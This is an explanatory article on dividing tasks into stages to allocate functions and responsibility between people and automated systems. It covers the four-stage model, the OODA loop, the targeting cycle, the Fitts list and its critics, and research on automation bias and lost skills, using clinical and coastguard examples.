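# Dividing tasks into stages to assign responsibility between people and automated systems

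## What is divided, and what responsibility means

Function allocation means deciding, when designing a system, which parts of a job people will do and which parts machines will do. Pilots share flying with autopilots, for example, and radiologists share reading scans with image-analysis software. A common method is to split the job into steps, such as gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting, and assign each step separately. Engineers do this for cockpits and control rooms, armed forces do it for the steps from finding a target to striking it, and regulators do it when they require a person to keep certain steps. They usually want the system to work safely, and they want to know who is responsible when it doesn't.

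The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2003 human factors design standard defines automation as a device or system that independently performs a function that a human used to carry out. Both a thermostat and a program that diagnoses disease fit this definition.

### A patient, a diagnosis and a pump

Suppose a hospital patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Somebody has to notice the fast pulse and low blood pressure, recognize them as signs of sepsis, choose a drug and a dose, and give the drug intravenously. Machines can take over any of these steps, and the hospital can decide separately for each one whether to use a machine.

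| Stage | Machine's version | Person's version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gathering information | A bedside monitor flags abnormal symptoms | A nurse takes readings and notices the change |
| Analysis | A program combines the symptoms into a diagnosis | A physician makes the diagnosis |
| Decision | A decision aid recommends a drug and dose | A physician chooses them |
| Action | An infusion pump feeds the drug into the vein | A nurse injects it |

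The task is the whole job, which here is getting the right treatment into a sick patient. A function is a piece of that work, whoever performs it. Measuring blood pressure is a function whether a nurse or a cuff on a timer does it. A stage is one step on the path from gathering information to acting, and it can include several functions. The decision stage, for example, includes picking the drug and calculating the dose. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) uses the same four stages, for designers deciding which functions to automate and to what extent. The military's OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) covers much the same path.

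The level of automation is how much of the work the machine does, within a stage or a whole task, and how far a person can intervene. The decision aid on the ward could list every suitable drug, narrow the list to three, or suggest one. It could also place the order itself once a physician approves, or place it unless a physician objects within a minute. Each of these options automates the decision stage at a higher level than the one before. Function allocation on this ward means deciding who or what performs each function, and choosing a level of automation wherever a machine is involved.

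A high level of automation at one stage does not require a high level at the next. A hospital could let software diagnose sepsis with no human input and leave treatment entirely to a physician. Or a physician could examine the patient and enter a diagnosis, and the software could then choose the drug and dose without anyone's approval.

Errors in an early stage still affect the later ones, whoever performs them. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the Epic Sepsis Model, an alert program that hundreds of US hospitals ran before anyone had evaluated it independently. When Wong and colleagues checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of the sepsis episodes, and about 88% of its alerts were false. A physician with full control over treatment can do little if nobody has noticed that the patient is ill. Staff could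 not easily have discovered the model's overall error rate, since they saw the alerts one patient at a time.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

Now suppose the decision aid recommends ten times the right dose because the supplier's engineers mishandled a unit conversion. The physician on duty approves the order, the pump delivers it, and the patient suffers serious harm. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* that the question "Who is responsible?" is too vague to answer as it stands. They build on a classification by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart to separate four senses in which an actor (a person, an institution or an AI system) can be responsible for an occurrence.

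Role-responsibility means having the job. The physician had a duty to check the order before approving it, and the hospital may have had a duty to test the software before wards relied on it. The decision aid's task was to calculate a dose. Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system can have tasks but not duties. It cannot have legal duties because no legal system treats it as a person, and it cannot have moral duties because it cannot choose to act otherwise. They also propose judging an assignment by whether the role is clear, suited to the context, achievable with the support available, and compatible with the actor's other duties. A duty to check two hundred orders an hour would not be achievable, even if the hospital had defined it clearly.

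Causal responsibility means having been a cause of the outcome, though not necessarily the only or most important one. Porter and colleagues suggest a test that lawyers call NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A condition passes if it belongs to a group of conditions that together were enough to produce the harm, and the group would not have been enough without it. Given the patient's condition, the conversion error, the approval and a working pump were together enough to produce the overdose, but no two of them would have been. All three were therefore causes, including the pump, which did exactly what its order specified.

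Deserving blame takes more than that. Porter and colleagues hold that an outcome is morally attributable to someone who helped cause it, could practically have chosen not to, and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. To deserve blame, the person must also have fallen short of a moral duty or of an expected standard of care and respect for others. A physician who had ample time and ignored an obviously absurd number meets all these conditions. If the screen did not show the units and she had only a few seconds per order, she probably does not meet them, and the engineers who skipped a test of the conversion are better candidates for blame.

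Legal liability means being open to punishment or having to pay compensation. In common-law countries, a negligence claim requires a duty of care, a breach of it, harm caused by the breach, and harm of a kind the duty covers. But a party that did nothing wrong can also be liable. If a court finds the physician negligent, her employer may have to pay under the rule of vicarious liability. The supplier may be liable under strict product liability without proof of carelessness, at least where the law counts software as a product. Porter and colleagues say liability requires causation, whereas *What's my role?* (2024), which draws on their classification, allows a party to be vicariously responsible for harm it did not help cause. The two positions are compatible because vicarious liability requires that the physician's negligence caused the harm, but not that her employer's own conduct did.

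So the physician could have the duty to check the order, the supplier's engineers much of the blame, and the hospital the liability. The pump is also among the causes, but it can bear neither blame nor liability. In practice, the law may not separate these roles so clearly. Porter and colleagues warn that a clinician can become a "liability sink", absorbing the legal consequences of a faulty recommendation because she is the easiest party to sue. Sánchez writes that under current law a clinician may be liable for following a wrong recommendation, or for disregarding available information if she rejects a correct one. In a September 2026 opinion article cited by Sánchez, Sokol reports that the body handling negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims in which AI was a possible factor.

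Authority differs from all four senses of responsibility. It is the power to carry out, change or stop a function, and the party that holds it is not always the one answerable for the result. If the hospital tells a nurse to watch the pump but lets only physicians halt an infusion, the nurse has a duty to watch but no authority to stop the infusion. Software that is allowed to start the pump by itself has authority over the infusion, but no one can sensibly blame it. The FAA tries to keep authority and responsibility together. It says automated systems must not remove the user from command, because the user is ultimately responsible for the task and automation can fail. It also advises that users should be able to override the machine, except when a person would have too little time to decide.

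### People beside machines

Engineers and lawyers often describe a person's authority by her position relative to a control loop. A person is in the loop if she must approve each action: the pump stays idle until a nurse presses start. She is on the loop if the machine acts by itself while she can watch and intervene, for example when the pump starts unless she cancels within sixty seconds, a period called a veto window. She is out of the loop if she can neither approve the machine's actions nor intervene. The FAA's scale of automation includes corresponding levels, in which the system acts upon user approval, allows a limited time to veto, or acts without human intervention.

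The speed of the action matters too. If a pump starts unannounced, a watchful nurse has plenty of time to stop it when it runs for six hours, but almost none when it delivers the whole dose within ten seconds. Human factors researchers also use "out of the loop" more loosely, for an operator who has lost track of what the machine is doing even though she can still stop it.

A hospital can satisfy these labels on paper. Sánchez points out that a clinician who countersigns a recommendation without examining it still meets a requirement for a "human in the loop". Whether her presence helps the patient depends partly on her situation awareness, which is her understanding of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. For example, she might see that the patient's blood pressure is falling, understand that the infection is getting worse, and expect the patient to need intensive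 care.

Complacency is checking a reliable machine too little. Parasuraman and Manzey's review of the experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. A nurse with six patients and a monitor that has been right all week is in that position.

Automation bias is following a machine's wrong advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it more broadly as over-reliance on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information, and the FAA also includes failures to notice problems that the machine missed. Sánchez reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell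 from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% even among very experienced ones. The researchers had made 12 of the 40 test suggestions wrong, a much higher error rate than a system in clinical use would have, so the experiment shows that radiologists are susceptible to automation bias but not how often it misleads them at work.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a much lower figure. Experts judged whether the proportion of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%, and in 38 of 560 AI-supported assessments (about 7%) they abandoned a correct judgment for wrong advice. In another 29, they corrected an error after seeing the advice. The 7% understates how often people give way to wrong advice, because the 560 assessments include those where the advice was right. Time pressure did not make experts switch to wrong advice more often, though the resulting errors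 appeared to be larger.

In practice, complacency and automation bias are hard to tell apart. Taib and colleagues, whose work Sánchez also covers, had ten breast-screening readers examine 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. The researchers call this automation bias, but it could also be complacency if readers looked less carefully where the AI gave no prompt. The sample was small and deliberately included many AI errors.

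Return-to-manual performance is how well a person does a task after the automation that was doing it fails, such as how well the physician diagnoses when the diagnostic program goes down. The nearest hospital evidence concerns work without AI after a period of using it, rather than a sudden breakdown. Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. The share of colonoscopies without AI in which the endoscopists found an adenoma fell from 28.4% in the three months before AI was introduced to 22.4% in the three months after. Sánchez treats this as only an early signal, since a change in the mix of patients could also explain the drop.

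### Two questions about dividing a task

Dividing a task into stages may lead to safer designs, since medical trials suggest that it matters where the machine hands over to the person. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, AI support in reading mammograms raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per thousand and cut the reading workload by 44%. Goh and colleagues (2024) gave physicians access to GPT-4, a now outdated language model, for difficult diagnostic cases. These physicians had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without access, while the model alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests that a clinician can check a marked spot on an image with little effort, while checking a finished diagnosis takes nearly as much reasoning as making one. Neither trial tested that explanation. If it is right, designers could use the stages to find where a human check is worth having.

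A completed allocation shows who had which task, but that is not enough to determine who should answer for the result. It is a reasonable start on tracing causes, and some researchers go further and try to measure each party's share of responsibility. But the table for the ward does not record whether the physician had time to read the order or what the supplier knew about the conversion error, and blame in the overdose case depended on facts of that kind.

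## Comparing people with machines: the Fitts list and its critics

Designers have long allocated functions by asking whether people or machines perform each one better. The best-known version of this comparison comes from a plan for research on US air traffic control, which ten psychologists wrote and Paul Fitts of Ohio State University edited. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) describes four possible roles for people in a future system: (1) having no part in operating it, (2) only monitoring automatic equipment, (3) performing certain critical functions while semi-automatic machinery does the rest, or (4) keeping most of the critical work, with better displays and computers. To help planners choose, the psychologists drew up 11 statements comparing people with machines, which engineers now call the Fitts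 list.

| People did better at | Machines did better at |
| --- | --- |
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Doing repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it |
| Storing a great deal for years and recalling what is relevant | Reasoning deductively, including calculation |
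| Reasoning inductively, from cases to principles | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

Some of these points rested on measurement. In one experiment, researchers blindfolded and disoriented pilots in the air, then let them see their instruments. The pilots took 1.55 seconds on average to begin correcting the aircraft. For other points, the psychologists admitted having little more than informed opinion. They compared people only with the machines of 1951, and wrote that nobody could foresee what later machines would do.

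Later designers drew a rule from the list that a function should be automated if machines do it better and otherwise given to a person. This is called the compensatory rule because each performer makes up for the other's weaknesses. Fitts and his co-authors were more cautious. They wanted planners to weigh cost, training, the upkeep of skills and even the length of a career, since controllers told them that fifteen years was a long time to last in the job. By dividing "responsibility" between men and machines, they meant deciding which would have the task, and their comparison did not address who would deserve blame for a collision.

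Under the leftover rule, designers automate whatever they can and give people the rest. *A Methodology for Allocating Nuclear Power Plant Control Functions* (Pulliam, Price and colleagues, 1983) described a constant tendency to automate up to the limit of affordable technology without asking whether a function ought to be automatic. Price and Pulliam had also looked through the histories of recent US defence projects. In *The Allocation of Functions in Man-Machine Systems*, they reported that they could not find one whose designers had allocated functions systematically across the whole system, although defence regulations required it.

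The two rules disagree about functions that a machine can perform but a person performs better. Suppose an experienced nurse can tell from a patient's appearance that he is getting worse, and a camera with software can do the same less accurately. A hospital would leave this task to the nurse under the compensatory rule but give it to the camera under the leftover rule. As machines improve, there are fewer such functions, so the compensatory rule does less to protect people from being left with only the functions machines can't perform.

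### Which statements still hold

The five statements in the machines' favour still describe conventional computers well, but they fit some newer systems less well. A language model, for example, can give different answers to the same question, which is a drawback in routine work.

Most of the six claims in people's favour no longer hold in general. Fitts and colleagues were impressed that the eye can pick out the flare of a match 15 miles away, but electronic detectors now register single photons. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) lists face recognition, lip-reading and answering basic knowledge questions among the things computers did better than people under certain circumstances. It also cites machine learning as a form of inductive reasoning, which no machine could do in 1951. More recently, AI support helped radiologists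 find more cancers in the Swedish mammography trial.

Machines have also become more flexible. In 1951 a machine could try only the solutions its designer had planned for. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (2025), a systematic review of 123 sources written with new nuclear plants in mind, describes AI systems that pursue goals and act somewhat independently of a human partner. According to the review, such technologies sometimes match or exceed people at tasks once considered uniquely human.

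Judgment is the hardest entry to assess. Nearly all the papers in the 2025 review that discuss keeping people in the loop say a person should retain authority over decisions, and the reviewers explain this partly by saying that machines cannot yet develop judgment and expertise. That reason is now weak, because GPT-4, already an old model, did better alone than unaided physicians on difficult diagnostic cases in a study by Goh and colleagues. But diagnosing from a prepared case is only part of medical judgment. Deciding how much risk a frail patient should accept, for example, depends on what the patient values, and we can't use test scores to determine who should make that choice.

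A general judgment about machines is of limited use to a designer, who has to choose a particular product. For example, some software is excellent at finding patterns in medical data, but the Epic Sepsis Model was not.

### Whether the comparison makes sense

In 1963, Jordan accepted the facts in every version of the list but objected to comparing people with machines. As de Winter and Dodou recount his argument, the comparison requires describing the person's work in the terms used for machines. Once engineers can describe a function that way, they can build a machine to perform it, generally better than a person does. The comparison therefore always leads designers to remove the person, and any function they cannot describe this way cannot be compared. Jordan preferred to call people and machines complementary, because people are flexible but inconsistent and machines are consistent but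 inflexible.

Fitts saw the same difficulty, writing in 1962 that if we cannot build a machine to match a person at some function, we don't yet understand how the person does it. De Winter and Dodou reply that the list explicitly includes human abilities, such as inductive reasoning, that nobody could describe mechanically.

Machine learning has weakened both the argument and the reply. Engineers can train software to find tumours in images without an exact account of how radiologists find them, so a machine can take over an ability that nobody has described exactly. Researchers can also compare people and machines without such an account by giving both the same cases, as Goh and colleagues did. Jordan's point about complementarity holds up better. In that study, physicians who could use GPT-4 did barely better than those who could not, and far worse than the model alone. A hospital could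 not have predicted the pair's performance from their separate scores.

Price objected on practical grounds. Designers had tried to replace the list with more elaborate methods and simulations, but Pulliam and colleagues found that most of these either never became usable tools or relied on large bodies of human performance data that "do not yet exist". Data on physical performance were easier to find, and their report has appendices on reaction times, tolerance of cold and the speed of manual data entry, but data on mental work were lacking. Price and Pulliam judged most methods helpful for tasks that combine perception and movement, but not for the cognitive tasks central to running a reactor or a spacecraft. Price also objected in 1985 that the list makes no allowance for tasks that neither people nor machines do well, or that both do equally well.

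Their own method for nuclear control rooms needs less data. Some allocations are obvious. A machine must act where radiation keeps people out or where a response has to be faster than human reactions, and a person must act where someone has to devise a strategy or interpret an event. For the remaining functions, a team that includes a human factors specialist makes a provisional choice. The team then tests whether people can do their assigned tasks, asks whether the resulting job is coherent and acceptable, and revises the design.

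Forty years later, the data problem has eased only in places. In the 2025 review, more than 39% of the sources used purely qualitative frameworks and nearly 25% quantitative ones, and the quantitative ones were not significantly newer. One quantitative framework, which divides an assembly job between a worker and a robot, avoids the need for reference tables by measuring the worker's speed and errors. When these worsen, it gives the robot more of the work until the worker recovers. This suits assembly, where mistakes show up at once, better than diagnosis, where they may take days to come to light. A full table of what people and machines each do better may never exist, because machines would change before the measurements of people were finished.

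### What automation leaves people to do

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, raised an objection that even perfect data would not answer. It concerns operators in a factory or power station where most of the control is automatic. She wrote that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and tries to eliminate them still leaves them the tasks he cannot think how to automate. This is the leftover rule, though she did not use the name. Typically the operators must watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, and automation makes them worse at both.

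Taking over from an automated system requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator can shift a process to a new level smoothly with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. Someone who used to run the plant by hand and now only monitors it may now be inexperienced. Yet taking over requires an especially good operator, since something has already gone wrong. The operator also lacks a current picture of the process. Operators of manual plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for the process, whereas an operator responding to a sudden failure has to act on very little information.

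Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cited Mackworth's vigilance experiments, which showed that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for much more than half an hour when almost nothing happens. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't help much, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators may also be unable to check a computer's decisions. If a company installed the computer because it decides faster and better than they do, they have no good basis for telling which decisions to reject.

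Bainbridge suggested that operators could control the plant by hand for part of each shift or practise on simulators, and that plants that can shut down cheaply should do so automatically. But an aircraft in flight cannot shut down, and the most dependable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. She based her argument on other people's studies and did not test it herself. The fall in the Polish endoscopists' detection rate after AI was introduced is consistent with her argument but, for the reasons Sánchez gave, is weak evidence for it.

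The compensatory rule avoids part of this problem. Because people monitor badly, a designer who applied the rule would give monitoring to a machine. She would still assign improvisation to people, who can hardly improvise well in a process they no longer run. Bainbridge agreed with several earlier writers that the Fitts list was no longer sufficient, because designers who used it did not consider how people and computers would work together or how operators would keep their skills and motivation.

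Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, went further and rejected lists of what men and machines "are better at" (the MABA-MABA of the title) altogether. Allocating tasks by comparison assumes that a machine can take over one piece of work and leave the rest unchanged. In their view, automation transforms the work, and people have to adapt their skills and routines to it. For instance, a hospital might install sepsis alerts so that nurses don't have to notice sick patients themselves. If most of the alerts are false, the nurses have the new job of deciding which ones to ignore, which requires a skill that was not on the designer's list. Dekker and Woods wanted designers to ask how to make people and automation "get along together", a question that later researchers turned into design methods based on teamwork.

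In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) have since applied Bainbridge's idea to human factors engineering. They use "irony" to mean a solution that makes a problem worse, and apply the term to the field's reliance on training, procedures, design and automation.

Even if designers give up allocation, somebody still has to decide whether the infusion pump may start by itself. Lintern, whom de Winter and Dodou cite, replied to Dekker and his colleagues that nobody who wants to work with engineers can seriously abandon the question of who does what. Dekker and Woods are right about the effects of a change, but a designer can accept their point and still allocate tasks, as long as she treats each allocation as a guess about a new job and tests it.

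### The list as a scientific theory

De Winter and Dodou give the fullest defence of the list. They treat it as a theory that explains how engineers have already allocated functions, rather than as instructions for allocating them, and judge it on six criteria from the cognitive sciences.

- **Plausibility:** engineers do automate mainly for better performance, such as more speed or precision at lower cost.
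- **Explanatory adequacy:** the statements do not contradict one another, and they rest on what psychologists knew about human limits.
- **Interpretability:** anyone can understand the list.
- **Simplicity:** it has no equations or interconnected parts.
- **Descriptive adequacy:** in actual systems, computers mostly collect data and run automatic controls, while operators diagnose, plan and decide.
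- **Generalisability:** the list covers physical and mental functions and, "more arguably", remains valid over time.

The first four seem fair. The fifth supports the compensatory rule less than it appears to, because the leftover rule predicts much the same pattern. Routine work was easy to automate and diagnosis was hard, so designers who never compared people with machines would also have left diagnosis to the operators. The sixth is much weaker now than in 2011, when the argument could rely on the unfulfilled promises of artificial intelligence and on people's remaining role in perceiving patterns and reasoning inductively. The defence also gives designers no advice, since describing past allocations well does not show that they were wise. Fitts himself came to call the list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

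The defence is convincing on the history. Fitts and colleagues had described much of Bainbridge's problem 32 years before she did, citing the same vigilance research by Mackworth. They urged great caution about assuming that people could monitor complex machines and take over in a breakdown. They warned that a pilot who relies too much on the autopilot may lose some manual flying skill. They also wrote that nobody can decide well in an emergency without understanding the traffic at that moment and just before it, which is close to what researchers now call situation awareness.

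The psychologists concluded that machines should monitor people. Railways had long worked this way, with staff keeping the trains moving and automatic equipment guarding against collisions. In air traffic control, the psychologists wanted equipment that would prevent anyone from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. A pump that blocks any dose above a set limit applies the same idea, and could have stopped the tenfold overdose that the physician approved.

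This reduces the monitoring that people must do but does not end it, because someone must still notice when the monitor itself stops working, a problem Bainbridge raised about alarm systems. Such automation also changes who has authority. A pump with a fixed limit can block an unusual dose that a physician has good reason to give, even though she still has the duty to treat the patient. The FAA, by contrast, advises that users should normally be able to override automation.

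### Lists and stages

Few of the papers in the 2025 review mention the Fitts list by name, but the reviewers see its influence in the four-stage model of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens. They read that model as recommending machines for lower-level work, such as perceiving and identifying, and people for decisions. A designer who allocates stages for that reason is still comparing people with machines, so Price's objection applies. It may apply more strongly, because a stage is broader than the functions in it. On the ward, the decision stage includes both choosing a drug and calculating the dose. Software could be better than people at one and worse at the other, so data on who is better at "deciding" would not help the designer.

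Designers can also use stages without comparing people with machines. They can lay out the possible ways to divide a task, then choose one for its cost or safety, or because the law requires a person at some point. The part of Jordan's objection that concerns comparing people with machines does not apply to stage models used this way, and progress in AI does not refute them. If software becomes better than physicians at reading scans, an entry on the Fitts list is wrong, but a person or machine must still gather the information, analyse it, decide and act.

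Bainbridge's objection applies to both methods. Suppose a hospital automates the gathering and analysis of information and leaves treatment decisions to physicians. When the diagnostic program fails, a physician must diagnose without recent practice and without having followed the patient's decline. A table of stages shows which machines her decision depends on, so the hospital can see where she will need practice, but not how much practice is enough.

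The objection from Dekker and Woods may be even more serious for stages than for lists, because designers who automate one stage tend to assume that the others stay the same. A physician who gathered the facts herself also learned things that no diagnostic program passes on, such as how unsure the nurse sounded about a reading. After automation, she still makes the decision, but she has different information and must also judge whether to believe the program.

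## How stage models break up a task

In a stage model, each stage takes an input, processes it and passes the result to the next stage. Psychologists, soldiers and engineers built the main models for different purposes, and they don't all put the same function in the same stage. Suppose a coastguard patrol boat is out at night when its radar picks up a vessel without lights, heading for an empty stretch of coast. The crew have to work out what the vessel is, decide what to do about it and perhaps stop it. The models differ in how many stages they divide this task into and where each stage begins.

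### The four-stage model

The stages of the four-stage model come from psychology. In the decades after the Second World War, many psychologists described a person as an information processor who takes in signals, interprets them, chooses a response and makes it. Rasmussen (1974), in *The human data processor as a system component*, applied this idea to people who run industrial plants. He described an operator as turning data about the state of the plant into actions that suit the operator's current goal. Rasmussen granted that a human being is "far more than a mechanistic data processor". But he argued that a designer has to plan the work of people and instruments as one system and therefore needs compatible descriptions of both, an approach Jordan had objected to.

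Parasuraman and colleagues reduced such theories to four steps and gave each a counterpart that a machine could perform. They acknowledged that this greatly simplifies human thinking and that the steps overlap in people.

Information acquisition takes in raw signals and passes on selected readings. On the patrol boat, the radar receives echoes from waves, birds and hulls, and a person or an automated system has to pick out the echo that matters. Information analysis turns the readings into an account of the situation, including predictions. In this case, the analysis is that the vessel isn't broadcasting its identity, as larger ships must, and will reach the beach in forty minutes at its present speed. Decision and action selection uses that account to choose an action, such as cutting the vessel off instead of following it. Action implementation carries out the choice by steering the boat,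 hailing the vessel and sending a boarding party across.

### Boyd's loop

John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, developed the OODA loop from his studies of air combat and military history. He wanted to explain how one side can win by disrupting the other side's decisions. Most people know the loop as four boxes in a circle. According to *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, a post on Slightly East of New, a blog about Boyd's ideas, he was using the phrase by the mid-1970s but never wrote down what the loop was. As late as 1989 he still presented it as an even simpler straight sequence.

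Boyd first defined the OODA loop on paper in his last briefing, which he finished in January 1996. *Deconstructing The Essence of Winning and Losing* (2025), a post on the blog Slightly East of New by someone who helped him draw the diagram, reports that the two argued mostly about the arrows inside the orientation box. Boyd was particularly worried about arrows running from new information and previous experiences into genetic heritage, presumably because neither can change a person's genes. In the end he connected every element in the box to every other.

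The finished diagram, in Boyd's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, has many more connections than the four-box version. Observation takes in outside information, unfolding circumstances and the effects of one's own dealings with the environment. It feeds orientation, which contains five linked elements: genetic heritage, cultural traditions, previous experiences, new information, and analysis and synthesis. Orientation feeds decision, which Boyd also labelled "hypothesis", and decision feeds action, which he also labelled "test". Both decision and action feed back into observation.

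Two further arrows leave orientation, and Boyd labelled both "implicit guidance and control". One runs back to observation, since what people already believe affects where they look. The other bypasses decision and runs directly to action, as when a helmsman sees a wave about to hit the side of the boat and turns into it without choosing among options. *Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy*, by the NASA engineers Proud, Hart and Mrozinski, reproduces a note in which Boyd wrote that orientation shapes the other three stages and is reshaped by whatever comes in through observation.

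The patrol boat example shows why he gave orientation so much weight. Given the same radar echo, a crew that has spent a month chasing smugglers will probably see the unlit vessel as another smuggler, while a crew that has just come from a search for a missing fishing boat may see someone with a dead battery.

Blaha (2018), in *Interactive OODA Processes for Operational Joint Human-Machine Intelligence*, describes orientation as producing a mental model of the situation. In the decision stage, a person chooses among hypotheses and possible responses, or goes back to observe more. The results of an action affect the next decision only after the person has observed them and fitted them into the model. If the crew hail the vessel and get no reply, they still have to work out whether the skipper is ignoring them or has no radio.

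The orientation stage of Boyd's loop covers so much that a designer can't easily build anything from it. Blaha reports that critics found the loop too general to implement, and several proposed more detailed versions. In 2004 Rousseau and Breton renamed the stages data-gathering, situation-understanding, action-selection and action-implementation to make them programmable. These names nearly match those in the four-stage model. They are more precise than Boyd's, but they no longer refer to the culture and experience that he put at the centre.

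### The targeting cycle

The targeting cycle describes the steps a military organisation takes to deal with a particular object: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Several units may share the work. The Lightning Press' *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)*, a commercial summary of US doctrine, notes that forces also use this "kill chain" for nonlethal purposes, including airdrops and information operations.

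US joint doctrine, in *JP 3-60* (2018), gives these steps for dynamic targeting. The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* distinguishes this from deliberate targeting, which normally deals with plans 72 to 96 hours ahead. Dynamic targeting is for targets, such as the unlit vessel, that turn up or become important after the day's orders have gone out.

Finding means searching for and detecting a possible target. Fixing establishes what the object is and exactly where it is, and tracking keeps that information current. In the step called "target", the force matches the object with a means of acting on it, checks for restrictions and obtains approval. Most of the decision to use force is therefore made in this step, and that decision is also a central concern in the law on autonomous weapons. Engaging carries out the decision, and assessing establishes whether it had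 the intended effect. The steps overlap in practice, since a crew has to keep tracking a moving vessel while a commander considers what to do about it.

Even members of the same alliance may need to specify which step a function belongs in. In a reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9* (2016), Italy holds that forces should obtain positive identification of a target during the execution phase only in dynamic targeting, and that they should do so in the fix step. Italy cites a version of the cycle with an additional step, "exploit".

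### Two engineering loops

Roboticists use a shorter loop, sense-plan-act. In the sensing stage, a robot turns readings from its cameras and other sensors into a model of its surroundings. In the planning stage, it uses that model to search for a series of movements that would achieve a goal. In the acting stage, it sends the movements to its motors, and then it senses again. Planning includes generating options and choosing one, so there is no separate decision stage. The loop works badly when the surroundings change faster than the robot can plan. In the 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks built robots that avoided this delay by connecting sensors directly to movements, without a central plan.

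Software engineers use the monitor-analyse-plan-execute model for computer systems that manage themselves. In a program that keeps a website running, the monitoring stage collects measurements such as response times and condenses them into a report. The analysis stage uses the report to determine whether anything needs to change. If the site has become too slow, the planning stage works out a remedy, such as adding two servers, and the execution stage carries it out. All four stages draw on a shared store of knowledge, which is the K in the model's common abbreviation, MAPE-K. The model splits what a person would call the decision between analysis, which determines whether to act, and planning, which determines how.

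Engineers designed both loops for machines that perform every stage themselves. *Do We Have the Knowledge We Need* (Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues, 2026) points out that such frameworks do not cover cases in which people and AI share the work. It proposes a loop of trigger, decision and execution, with optional controls after the last two. A person, a machine or both can perform each stage. In one example, a factory checks the paint on car parts. The arrival of a part is the trigger, testing it for defects is the decision, and sorting it is the execution. In the four-stage model, looking for defects would be mostly acquisition and analysis, and only choosing whether to accept or reject the part would be a decision.

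### The interception in three models

| What happens | OODA loop | Four-stage model | Targeting cycle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Radar picks up an unlit vessel | Observe | Information acquisition | Find |
| The crew compare it with identity broadcasts and camera images, and suspect smuggling | Orient | Information analysis | Fix |
| Radar follows the vessel and software predicts where it will land | Observe and orient | Information acquisition and analysis | Track |
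| Someone lists ways of stopping it | Orient or decide | Decision and action selection | Target |
| The commander chooses to cut it off and obtains permission | Decide | Decision and action selection | Target |
| The boat cuts it off and a party boards | Act | Action implementation | Engage |
| The crew check whether the vessel has stopped and what it carries | Observe, on the next pass | Information acquisition, on the next pass | Assess |

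The models agree on which stage the radar contact and the boarding belong to, but differ most over where to put the list of ways to stop the vessel. Proud and colleagues noticed that the four-stage model closely resembles the OODA loop, and used Boyd's names when they wrote scales of autonomy for spacecraft. They put listing the options in the orient stage and ranking them in the decide stage. Parasuraman and colleagues put both in the decision stage.

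The choice of definition matters if the coastguard promises to leave the decision to people. Suppose software lists three ways of stopping the vessel and the commander picks one. She has performed the whole decision stage on the NASA engineers' definition, but on the other definition the software has performed part of it, and an important part if it left the best option off the list. A designer would also struggle to find the right level for this software on the NASA scales, because their descriptions of the eight levels for orienting mention analysing, predicting and interpreting data but never options.

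Suspecting the vessel of smuggling is also hard to assign to a stage. It counts as analysis in the four-stage model and as part of fixing in the targeting cycle. But Blaha includes choosing among hypotheses about the environment in the decide stage, which fits Boyd's label for that stage. On her reading, the crew have already made one decision before they consider how to respond.

Only the targeting cycle has a separate step for checking results, though the OODA loop covers this with feedback. Designers can also run the four-stage model as a cycle, but if they write it as a table with four rows, they may forget to assign anyone to check whether the action worked. On the patrol boat, that could mean nobody notices the suspects throwing their cargo overboard.

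### Experts who skip stages

Studies of experienced people at work challenge all of these sequences. Rasmussen asked workers in thermal power stations to think aloud as they worked. *A Comparison of the Decision Ladder Template and the Recognition-Primed Decision Model* (Naikar, 2010) recounts that the workers mentioned very little planning and hardly ever compared alternatives. They seemed to know at once what was going on, and they described their reasoning in detail only when a task was unfamiliar.

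Rasmussen drew a decision ladder to represent both kinds of behaviour. Its two legs meet at the top. The left leg climbs from an alert, through observation, to identifying the state of the system. At the top, the person predicts consequences, weighs options and chooses a goal. The right leg descends from choosing tasks, through planning a procedure, to carrying it out. Between these activities, the ladder marks the states of knowledge they produce, such as knowing what state the system is in.

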